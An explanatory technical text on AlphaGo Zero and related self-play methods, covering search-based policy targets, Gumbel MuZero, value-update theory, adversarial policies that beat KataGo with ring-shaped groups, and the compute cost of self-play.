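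After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time per side. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48.

The second run used a 40-block network and lasted about 40 days, during which the program played 29 million games against itself. The finished program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same network design and learning algorithm, but it started from human games and kept the rollouts and hand-designed features. DeepMind also held a tournament at five seconds per move.

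| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | not stated | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Without search, the network came within 90 rating points of AlphaGo Fan. Searching for five seconds per move added 2,130 points. The gain from search was smaller during training, because self-play searches took only about 0.4 seconds. Braun's chess program shows a similar pattern. Its network was rated 1,658 alone, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move and 3,251 with 100,000, so half of the gain came from the first 100 simulations.

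Tian and colleagues ran the best outside check of the method. Their program won all 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. It thought for up to 50 seconds per move, and the professionals had no time limit. The network in those games came from an early training run that nobody can repeat exactly because its code changed along the way. The network from their documented run was about 150 Elo points stronger.

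### Learning from people instead

To test whether human games would have worked better, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. This network was much stronger at first, but the self-taught player, which used the same search, overtook it within 24 hours.

In professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-taught network predicted 49.0%. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. (One sentence in the author manuscript reverses this comparison, contrary to the manuscript's own table.) These results fit the suggestion by Silver and colleagues that the self-taught network had learned a different way of playing.

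The experiment does not isolate the effect of human data. The human-trained network learned from a single chosen move in each position, while AlphaGo Zero learned from visit counts. The human games were also a fixed set, so the network's training targets never improved. AlphaGo Master comes closer to a fair test because it started from human games and then went through the same training loop. But it also differed in its input features and its use of rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's win over Master shows that a program can do without human games, but leaves open whether they would have hurt AlphaGo Zero.

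### How it differs from Expert Iteration

The two groups worked independently. Anthony and colleagues released the first version of their paper, which had only policy networks, after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before it was published. They developed their value networks before DeepMind's paper came out but published them afterwards.

An appendix to the Expert Iteration paper sets out where the two programs part ways.

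| | Expert Iteration on Hex | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source of results for the value target | Games by the apprentice, without search | Games by the expert, with search |
| Positions kept | One per game | Every position |
| Scoring a new position in the tree | Value network and rollouts | Value output alone |
| Replacing the expert | After each round, without a test | After a win rate above 55% in 400 games |
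| Getting neglected moves tried | UCT's own exploration bonus | Random noise in the root priors |
| Starting point | A network that imitates plain MCTS | A random network |
| Value loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |

Most of these differences follow from the amount of computation available. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as they did. This let DeepMind use the expert's games for the value target and keep every position. The 2016 attempt with human games had failed because positions from the same game share a result, but self-play produced enough data for DeepMind to give the value and policy terms equal weight. When it trained the same design on human games, it had to cut the weight of the value term to one hundredth to avoid overfitting.

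Anthony and colleagues saved work early in training, when a value network has little to learn from, by using rollouts and by first imitating plain MCTS, though they did not consider the imitation stage essential in Hex. Their expert also used a shortcut called RAVE, which credits a move with the results of simulations that played it later, because a point worth taking later in a Hex game is often worth taking now.

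Testing each new expert would have taken the Expert Iteration researchers too long relative to their training time, and they did not find it necessary. They did not need root noise to make sure every move was considered, because plain UCT tries every move at the root at least once, but they do not know whether noise would have helped in Hex.

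## Why search gives the network a better target, and when it does not

The three-move search worked out by hand for AlphaGo Zero started with priors of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, and produced a training target of 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The network's value estimates were -0.2 for A, +0.4 for B and 0.0 for C. If those estimates are right, a player who samples moves from the prior has an expected value of 0.6 × (-0.2) + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.00, and one who samples from the target has an expected value of 0.25 × (-0.2) + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.25. In a game without draws, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 62.5%. A network that learned the target perfectly would get the same improvement without searching.

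Now suppose that B has a strong reply which the network misjudges, so that B is really worth -0.5. The search runs as before because it uses only the network's estimates. The prior policy is now worth 0.6 × (-0.2) + 0.3 × (-0.5) = -0.27, and the target 0.25 × (-0.2) + 0.75 × (-0.5) = -0.425. Training on this target makes the network play the worst move more often.

The search also never tried C in its eight simulations, so the target would have been the same even if C had been worth +0.9.

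A search can produce a bad target because its values are wrong or because it was too short to try a good move. Better search rules greatly reduce the problem with short searches. Wrong values are harder to fix, because self-play may never produce the games that would correct them.

### Looking several moves ahead

Ordinary policy iteration looks only one move ahead. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) studies a version that looks h moves ahead. The planner finds the best sequence of h moves, using the old policy's value to score the final position, and plays the first move. With exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good as the old one in every position, just as with a single move. The number of rounds needed to guarantee optimal play is roughly inversely proportional to h.

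Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe a one-player game in which moving left ends the game with a reward of 1. Moving right leads to a second choice, where left ends the game with -3 and right with 2. The starting policy picks each move half the time, so moving right at the start is worth (-3 + 2) / 2 = -0.5, and an improvement step that looks one move ahead chooses left. A second round finds that right is the better first move, because by then the policy has learned to go right at the second choice. A two-move lookahead finds this in one round. With 1,003 simulations, Frankston and Howard's own search values moving right at the start at 1.98 and gives it a probability of 98.4%.

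MCTS does something similar without a fixed depth. As a position inside the tree receives more simulations, a larger share of them go to its better moves, so the average result passed up to the root moves towards the result of good play from that position. The search then compares moves at the root by what happens when both sides continue sensibly, whereas the prior is the network's output before any search. The target can therefore be better than the policy that guided the search, but the improvement depends on the values at the edge of the tree.

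### Visit counts as a compromise with the prior

AlphaGo Zero's designers built the PUCT rule by hand, and it isn't obvious why the share of visits that each move receives should make a good policy. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that the visit shares approximate the solution to a simple problem. Among all policies y, the problem is to find the one that maximises

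Σₐ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

Here Q(a) is the search's average result for move a, p is the prior, and KL(p, y) = Σₐ p(a) · log[p(a) / y(a)] measures how far y is from the prior. The first term is the expected value of playing y. Maximising it alone would put all the probability on the move with the best average. The second term penalises distance from the prior, and becomes very large if y gives almost no probability to a move that is plausible under the prior. Researchers call this kind of problem regularised policy optimisation.

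The weight of the penalty is λ = c · √N / (k + N), where N is the number of simulations, k is the number of legal moves and c is the constant from PUCT. The weight shrinks as the search goes on, for example from 0.257 after 8 simulations to 0.035 after 800 with three legal moves and c = 1. The search therefore stays close to the prior when it is short and relies more on its own results as it gets longer.

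The exact solution is y(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-move example, α is 0.506 and the solution is 0.22 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.05 for C. Its expected value is 0.25, the same as for the visit shares, but C keeps a small probability instead of dropping to zero.

Frankston and Howard explain why PUCT ends up near this policy. If we ignore a 1 in the denominator of the PUCT formula, the exact solution is the policy that gives every move the same PUCT score, which is 0.506 in the example. PUCT always takes the move with the highest score, and each visit lowers that move's exploration bonus, so the scores tend to even out. Similarly, Grill and colleagues proved that PUCT always picks a move whose share of the visits is no higher than its share in the exact solution. (They add one visit to every move to avoid dividing by zero.)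 They also showed that a variant of the older UCT rule that includes a prior solves a similar problem with a different penalty.

The approximation is poor when simulations are few. If the values stay fixed during the search, no move's share can differ from the exact solution by more than (k − 1) / (k + N). For an Atari game with 18 possible actions, this limit is 0.25 after 50 simulations and 0.74 after 5. Grill and colleagues give three reasons to expect trouble in short searches:

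- When a simulation finds a promising new position, the search may need many more simulations before the visit shares reflect it. The exact solution uses the values directly, so it changes at once.
- Visit shares are ratios of whole numbers. With five simulations, a move can have a share of 0.2 or 0.4 but nothing in between.
- A move that receives no visits cannot gain probability, however good it is.

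One experiment tested whether this matters by changing MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of the game instead of its actual rules. The modified program used the exact solution in place of visit counts for choosing actions, for choosing paths inside the tree, and as the training target. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, averaged over eight runs, it learned faster and ended much stronger than the original at 5 simulations per move. The two programs became comparable at about 24 simulations, and at 50 the modified one was only slightly ahead. The settings had been tuned for the original program, so they did not favor the modified one.

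They also tested the three changes separately. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the better training target. At 50, the target made no noticeable difference, and the gain came from using the exact solution to choose paths inside the tree. That fits the explanation, because even in a long search most positions below the root receive only a few visits. The same pattern appeared in a simulated running task with 30 effective actions, with a large advantage at 4 simulations and faster learning to the same final level at 50.

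### Guaranteed improvement from a few simulations

The exact solution makes better use of the moves that a search has tried, but the search still has to choose which moves to try. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this choice goes wrong. Suppose three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from the prior earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most likely moves, finds their correct values and plays the better one earns 0, which is worse than not searching.

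AlphaZero's random noise at the root sometimes brings the third move into the search, but it gives no guarantee of improvement either, because it can also disturb a prior that was already optimal. Danihelka and colleagues use random numbers in a more careful way. Their method works from each move's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability:

1. Draw a random number g(a) for every move from the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many random values, and add it to the move's logit.
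2. Search the n moves with the highest totals, and find the value q(a) of each.
3. Play the move with the highest g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any increasing function.

Because the random numbers g(a) come from a Gumbel distribution, choosing the move with the highest g(a) + logit(a) is equivalent to drawing a move at random from the policy. That move is always among the n that the program searches. In step 3, the program reuses the same random numbers, so it can switch from that move to another only if the other has a higher value. The chosen move is therefore always at least as good as the one the policy would have drawn, and the average result cannot fall.

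In the example with values 0, 0 and 1, two simulations include the third move about 49% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the average result rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

The guarantee assumes that the values are correct. If the search overrates B, as in the opening example, this method will switch to B too. Danihelka and colleagues varied how heavily σ weighted the values against the prior in the Atari game Beam Rider, where a single screen does not show everything that matters. Very heavy weights made the program play worse. With a moderate weight, the prior limits the effect of unreliable values.

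With more simulations, the program can visit moves repeatedly. It then uses Sequential Halving, which splits the simulations into equal phases and drops the weaker half of the moves after each phase. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, there are four phases of 50 simulations. Each move gets about 3 in the first phase, and the last two moves get about 25 each in the final phase. PUCT is designed to keep the average result high throughout the search, which makes sense lower in the tree, where those results feed into the estimates above. At the root, only the final choice matters, so the search can try doubtful moves without hurting the result.

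The training target changes as well. The program assigns each unvisited move an estimate of the policy's average value, which treats the move as neither good nor bad. It then adds σ of each move's value to that move's logit and converts the totals back to probabilities. In the three-move example, the average value under the prior is 0.00, so the unvisited move C gets 0.00. With σ(q) = 5q, the target is 0.09 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.04 for C. C loses some probability because B gains a lot, but it doesn't drop to zero for lack of a visit.

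Danihelka and colleagues trained programs on 9×9 Go with 2 to 200 simulations per move, then measured their strength in matches where every program used 800. MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations, while the new version, Gumbel MuZero, learned reliably with 2. On Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2. In the Atari runs with up to 18 simulations, Gumbel MuZero visited each sampled action once and never used Sequential Halving, so its gain there must come from how it samples and chooses actions.

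The Gumbel methods make search usable with far fewer simulations, but their advantage mostly disappears when simulations are plentiful. On full-size Go, with 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero, and on chess Gumbel AlphaZero was competitive with AlphaZero. This suggests that AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move and root noise had already compensated for most of the weaknesses in visit counts.

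### Searches built on the exact solution

Two papers from 2026 extend the idea by changing how the search runs, as well as how it ends. Frankston and Howard compute Grill and colleagues' solution at every position in the tree, working from the bottom up. Their search divides the simulations among the moves in proportion to the prior, then does the same in each resulting position, instead of choosing each path in response to earlier results. All positions at the same depth can therefore go through the network together, which suits the hardware.

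At equal numbers of simulations, this search is slightly weaker than standard MCTS. With 256 simulations each, it lost by an average of 4.0 discs over 64 games of Othello. With 512 simulations against 256 for MCTS, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and took 0.18 seconds per game, compared with 2.3 seconds for MCTS. In training on Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes, it reached the same quality as MCTS in about a third of the time.

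Frankston and Howard's search helps less with neglected moves. The prior decides how many simulations a move gets, and results from other moves cannot change that during the search. With 500 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.001 has only about an even chance of getting one. They plan an adaptive version that would repeat the search with updated policies.

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) deals with parallel search. PUCT is deterministic, so simulations that start at the same moment would all follow the same path. AlphaGo Zero spreads them out by recording temporary losses, but the changed search no longer corresponds to a clear improvement of the policy. Oren and colleagues instead draw each path at random from an improved policy like the one in Gumbel MuZero, and correct for the duplicates that remain. Their search matched or outperformed the usual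 parallel methods on tasks including chess, Go on two board sizes, simulated robots, and a language model playing the puzzle game Sokoban.

Their guarantee, like those before it, concerns the values that the search uses. As they point out, a policy can improve under those values without improving in the real game, so none of these methods helps when B is really worth -0.5.

### When the whole loop improves

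A good target is only half of a round, since the network still has to learn it, and the positions that it meets will change once it plays differently. Sun and colleagues prove a bound that covers the whole round. In a form where a larger number is better, it is:

gain ≥ Δ + G / (1 − γ) − β · ε / (1 − γ)²

The gain is the improvement of the new network over the old one. Δ is how much better the search plays than the old network. G is the new network's average advantage per move over the search in the positions the old network reaches, and ε is the size of the largest such difference in any position. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. β limits how far the new network's move probabilities may be from the old network's.

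Earlier theories of approximate policy iteration had terms like G and ε but no Δ. The search adds Δ, which explains why copying a search can improve a policy faster than small adjustments based on random trials. The last term accounts for the loss that changing the policy can cause. A network that plays very differently will reach positions that did not appear in its training data, and its errors there can cancel the gain.

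For example, suppose γ = 0.9, Δ = 0.5, G = 0.01 and ε = 0.2. With β = 0.01, the new network gains at least 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4. With β = 0.05, the last term grows to 1.0, so the bound no longer guarantees any gain. The network may well improve anyway, because the bound describes the worst case.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The search policy and the new network must each stay within a set distance of the old network, a restriction that neither Expert Iteration nor AlphaGo Zero imposes. The network must also be flexible enough to reproduce the search's policy. The Hex networks of Anthony and colleagues fell well short of this, although in many of their wrong predictions the predicted move may have been about as good as the search's. The theory also assumes a single player in a fixed environment, but in self-play the opponent changes along with the learner.

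Sun and colleagues also ask how good the policy is once the loop stops improving. If the search gains little over the network, and the network gains little over the search, then both are close to optimal, provided that training starts from a suitable range of positions. Each position has a ratio, which is how often an optimal player would visit it divided by how often training starts there. The bound multiplies the remaining error by the largest of these ratios. AlphaGo Zero starts every game from an empty board, so the ratio is infinite for every other position that an optimal player might reach, and the bound guarantees nothing. A loop can stop improving because it has reached perfect play, or because its games no longer expose its mistakes.

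### Learning from the right value

The bound for a whole round assumes that the program can judge positions accurately. In practice, the program also learns its value estimates, and Efroni and colleagues found that deep search can interact badly with the way a program updates them.

Many programs update a value before the game ends. They play m moves, add up the rewards, and add the current value estimate of the position they reach. Theorists had already shown that this works when the policy looks only one move ahead, because each round multiplies the largest error in the value estimates by at most γ, so the errors shrink towards zero. Efroni and colleagues proved that when the policy looks h moves ahead, with h greater than 1, the factor can be as large as γᵐ + γʰ. With γ = 0.97, m = 1 and h = 2, that is 1.91, so the largest error can nearly double in one round.

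They prove this with a game of four positions, using γ = 0.9 and a lookahead of two moves. From the start, moving right gives a reward of 1.9 and leads to a position with no further rewards. Moving up gives a reward of 1 and leads to a position that gives 1 on every move forever, so the true value of the start is 10. The current value estimates are 0 everywhere except at the position on the right, which is wrongly estimated at -10.

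The two-move search scores both moves at 1.9. The estimate of -10 doesn't affect the score because the search looks one move beyond that position and finds a way to a harmless one. Suppose the search breaks the tie by moving right. The ordinary update with m = 1 then uses the old estimate instead of the search result, which gives the start a value of 1.9 + 0.9 × (-10) = -7.1 and increases the error there from 10 to 17.1.

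The fix is to use the value that the search has computed for the next position, which here is 0. The start then gets a value of 1.9, and the error falls to 8.1. In general, this change multiplies the error by at most γʰ, so a deeper search makes learning faster. It also makes the program less sensitive to mistakes in its estimates. With γ = 0.9 and an exact search, the theoretical bound on the final policy's shortfall is 180 times the evaluation error for a lookahead of one move, and about 29 times for a lookahead of five.

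Efroni and colleagues tested both updates on small grid worlds, in which a program moves between squares with different rewards. The ordinary update took up to ten times as many steps to converge, and the gap narrowed as m grew. It still converged in the tests without added noise. They showed that the usual guarantee of convergence no longer holds for the ordinary update, but they did not prove that it ever fails to converge. In 1999, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver had compared the two kinds of update in a game-playing program, and the one that used the search's value, as the remedy does, did better.

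Efroni and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero could benefit too, since it does not train on the value found by its search. The danger they identify is probably small in this case, because AlphaGo Zero trains its value output on the final result of each game. No old estimate enters the target, and in their analysis the two updates become identical as m grows without limit. The problem is more serious for programs that learn from short stretches of play. Oren and colleagues note that some later programs do use the search's value in their targets.

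### Beating superhuman programs with bad Go

In the opening example, B would eventually lose games and the value network would learn from them, but only if the opponent found the strong reply. In self-play, the opponent is the same program, and if it also overlooks the reply, B keeps winning.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for mistakes of this kind in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by an improved version of the AlphaZero method. They trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It used the same kind of training loop, but played all of its games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began as a random network, so it would have lost almost every game to KataGo at full strength, which would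 have made early learning hard. Training therefore started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary, trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games against the latest KataGo network playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

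They repeated the attack against this protected version, and the second adversary found a more serious weakness. It induces KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then surrounds the group and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until one move before. The adversary needed about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It also beat KataGo without the extra rule:

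| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations. At 10 million simulations, it needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helps, but very slowly, probably because the network misjudges the ring of stones in nearly every position in the tree. Extra simulations therefore mostly add wrong values until a line of play reaches the capture.

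The adversary is a poor Go player that loses easily to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. A rating scale such as Elo assumes that players can be ordered by strength, so a program can reach the top and still have a weakness like this.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, the program of Tian and colleagues. These rates are low, but a player this weak should win no games. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack unaided. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more programs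 in the same way.

In theory, some idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They require each player to make the best response to the opponent's past play, which a network trained on its own games only approximates. Wang and colleagues show that the difference can be large even in a program far above human level.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, so that the search could label such positions and the game results could correct the network's value estimates. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary used a slightly different form of the ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network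 at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this repair after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer, and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's main developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings.

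For each repaired program, they trained new adversaries. The table gives the results for attacks that used rings.

| Repair | Simulations per move for the defender | Won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Games started from ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Games started from ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
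| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer program had the same weakness even though it had never trained on convolutional networks' games, so the type of network is unlikely to be the cause. The program was also strong, winning two of three games against professionals. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions. They can't rule out a more general limitation of neural networks.

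Rarity alone does not explain the results, because the networks in the nine-round experiment saw many rings. They learned to beat every earlier adversary in most games at moderate search, but still lost to new rings with a different size or a different group of stones inside. A human player would find all these variants about equally easy to handle. The networks seem to have learned particular ring positions without learning the general rule.

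Another attack on the December 2023 network, which did not use rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating earlier board positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, and fewer when KataGo searched longer.

The repairs did make attacks harder. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the program from the nine-round experiment, won 81% of its games against that program at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% against an unprotected KataGo at 4,096 simulations. Defending against any one known attack took little computing, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much, so Tseng and colleagues recommend work on faster ways to generate varied attacks. They also suggest training against a population of different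 opponents instead of a single copy of the program. This approach has worked in other games, but nobody had yet shown that it removes this weakness in Go.

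## Why search data is slow to produce, and how the cost is cut

Every policy target in the loop comes from a full search, which is far slower than the network that learns from it. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, published in 2014, three years before Expert Iteration, Guo, Singh and colleagues reported that plain MCTS took seconds to choose an action in an Atari game on their computer. The network they trained to imitate it took a ten-thousandth of a second.

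### Imitating a fixed search on Atari

Guo and colleagues wanted a program that could play at normal speed. Search scored much higher than the best learning program of the time, DeepMind's DQN, which learned from its own play without searching, but it was too slow to use in a live game. It also relied on information that human players don't have. The search ran inside the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console, so it could read the console's memory and try out sequences of actions before committing to one. For each decision it ran 10,000 simulations of up to 300 steps. (Pong needed only 500 simulations, and the driving game Enduro got 400 steps because its rewards come later.)

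For each of seven video games, the search played from start to finish 800 times, which took a few days on a multicore computer. Anthony and colleagues say the dataset contained 800,000 moves. The network learned from the last four screens, without access to the console's memory.

Guo and colleagues trained networks in three ways. The first network learned the search's estimated value for every action. The second learned only which action the search chose, and it scored higher than the first in four of the seven games. For the third, they collected the data in four batches of 200 games. The search played the first batch. In the later batches the latest network played, with a random action 5% of the time, and the search labelled each position the network reached. This is a form of DAgger, and it gave the best results overall. The table compares the third network with DQN and the search, all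 of which took 5% of their actions at random.

| Game | DQN | Network trained on search | Search | Network's score as a share of the search's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,388 | 7,233 | 74% |
| Breakout | 168 | 215 | 406 | 53% |
| Enduro | 470 | 601 | 788 | 76% |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 21 | 90% |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 13,189 | 18,850 | 70% |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,701 | 3,257 | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 670 | 2,354 | 28% |

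The network beat DQN in every game except Pong, where both were nearly perfect, but it scored below the search in all seven. More data would have closed some of the gap. On Enduro, doubling the number of games to 1,600 raised the network's score from 601 to 670 but required twice as much searching. The four screens may also leave out information that the search could read from memory.

The network also copied the search's weaknesses. In Seaquest, a submarine earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but collecting them takes longer than the search could look ahead. As a result, neither the search nor the network tried to rescue divers.

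Guo and colleagues generated their search data only once, because their search method never changed. In Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero, the search improves whenever the network does, so old targets go out of date and the program has to keep producing new ones.

### The bill for AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's shorter run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. If an average game lasted 200 moves, the number of simulations was

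4,900,000 × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 trillion.

Each simulation needs about one network evaluation. Training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion examples, so the program made about 1,100 evaluations during search for every example it trained on.

The same ratio comes from dividing the simulations per position by the number of times training uses each position. The games contained about 980 million positions, and training used each one about 1.46 times on average, so the ratio is 1,600 / 1.46, or about 1,100. A program can lower it by running fewer simulations per position or by training on each position more times.

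Training on an example typically takes three times as much computation as evaluating a position, because the program also has to run the network backwards to find out how to change the weights. Search still takes several hundred times as much computation as training.

The estimate is probably too high because it leaves out the reuse of the search tree between moves, early resignation, and simulations that reach the end of a game and need no network evaluation. It also omits the evaluation games, which would add about 6%. But it would have to be too high by a factor of several hundred for training to take more computation than generating the data.

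At about 0.4 seconds per search, playing these games one after another would have taken about 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run roughly 1,500 games at once.

AlphaZero also used far more hardware to generate games than to train the network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for game generation and 64 for training, or about 78 for each training chip. The training chips were a newer generation, so the ratio of actual computation was lower.

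Estimates of the total compute AlphaZero used for Go vary. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, estimates about 41 TPU-years. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, give about 1.5 million TPU-hours, or about 171 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years by Wu's count.

### Why one search is hard to split up

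A GPU can evaluate hundreds of positions together much faster than one by one. A single search has trouble supplying that many at once, because each simulation uses the results of earlier ones to choose its path. In the three-move example from the section on AlphaGo Zero, the search tried A once, got a disappointing result and moved on to B. If all eight simulations had started together, they would all have gone to A, because no results would have come back yet.

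AlphaGo Zero records temporary losses along each path to spread the simulations out, but each simulation still chooses its path with incomplete information. Braun measured the effect by having a fully trained chess network play a fixed opponent, with the network running 1,000 simulations per move.

| Simulations in progress at once | Elo rating | Duration of the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,823 | 18.1–18.5 minutes |
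| 4 | 2,804 | 3.4–3.8 minutes |
| 16 | 2,778 | 1.3–1.8 minutes |

The rating differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the match results, so at this search length a large gain in speed came with little loss of strength. With only 100 simulations per move, however, running 16 at once lowered the rating by about 235 points. A long search would eventually have visited most of the poorly chosen positions anyway, but a short one wastes a large share of its simulations on them.

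### Why many searches are easy

Searches from different positions don't depend on each other, so a program can run as many at once as its hardware allows. Anthony and colleagues point out that the result of a search, a list of visit shares, takes up well under a kilobyte. Machines with slow connections can therefore share the work.

Expert Iteration's searches are especially easy to run in parallel, because the apprentice finishes its games before the expert starts labelling, and the expert can search the positions in any order. In AlphaGo Zero, the search chooses the moves, so the search at move 51 can't start until the search at move 50 finishes, and only different games can run in parallel.

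To fill the GPU's batches, a program interleaves many searches. It follows one simulation in the first game until it reaches a new position, puts that position in a queue, and moves on to the next game. When the queue is long enough, the GPU evaluates everything in it, and each search resumes. Each search still runs one simulation at a time, so batching does not reduce its quality.

Braun's chess program ran four processes on each of eight GPUs, and each process interleaved 512 games, so 16,384 games were in progress at once. Each batch held up to 320 positions.

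Even with full batches, a GPU can sit idle while the CPU prepares the next batch. For each simulation, the CPU must walk down the tree, update a board, list the legal moves and encode the position for the network. When Braun cut the number of processes per GPU from four to two, the batches stayed full but simulations per second fell by 39%. On a machine limited to 24 CPU cores, a more efficient way of handing batches to the GPU raised the rate from about 215,000 to 496,000 simulations per second.

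### When the simulator is slow

The simulator computes the position that follows a move. In board games it only applies the rules, which takes far less time than a network evaluation. Hex is particularly quick to simulate because only one player can complete a connection and the order of the moves does not affect the result. A random rollout can therefore fill the board and check once who has won.

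Other problems have slower simulators. Guo and colleagues' search could need 10,000 × 300 = 3 million emulator steps for one decision, which would take almost 14 hours at the console's own speed of 60 frames per second. The search took only seconds because an emulator can run much faster than the console, but a physical machine can't be sped up this way.

If a simulator took 10 milliseconds per step, AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 trillion simulations would need about 500 years of processor time, on top of the network evaluations. More processors could share that work, but they would not make any single game finish sooner. A search of 1,600 simulations would take 16 seconds and a 200-move game would take 53 minutes, so the network would train on games that began at least that long ago.

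Batching network evaluations on the GPU does not shorten the time spent in the simulator, which usually runs elsewhere. Running fewer simulations, as the Gumbel methods do, reduces that time. So does replacing the simulator inside the tree with a learned model, as MuZero does.

### KataGo's mix of short and full searches

Wu's Go program KataGo, which started from random play and trained on fewer than 30 GPUs, showed that much of AlphaGo Zero's computation was avoidable. One of its main ways of saving computation addresses a conflict between the two things the network has to learn.

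A game of 200 moves gives 200 policy targets but only one result for the value output. Many quick games with short searches would therefore be better for learning values. But a short search mostly returns the network's own prior, so the policy output learns little from it. Informal experiments by Go programmers had suggested that the policy learns best from searches not far from AlphaZero's 800 simulations. Any fixed number of simulations is therefore a compromise between learning values and learning the policy.

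KataGo varies the number of simulations from move to move. At first it searched a random quarter of the moves with 600 simulations and the rest with 100. Only the fully searched positions become training examples. The short searches are used only to choose moves, and they leave out the random noise to make play as strong as possible.

KataGo averages 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 simulations per move. With the same amount of computation, it plays 2.7 times as many games, and therefore gets 2.7 times as many game results, as a program that always runs 600 simulations. But each policy target takes 225 / 0.25 = 900 simulations instead of 600, so KataGo gets a third fewer policy targets. After two days, Wu raised the simulation counts from 600 and 100 to 1,000 and 200.

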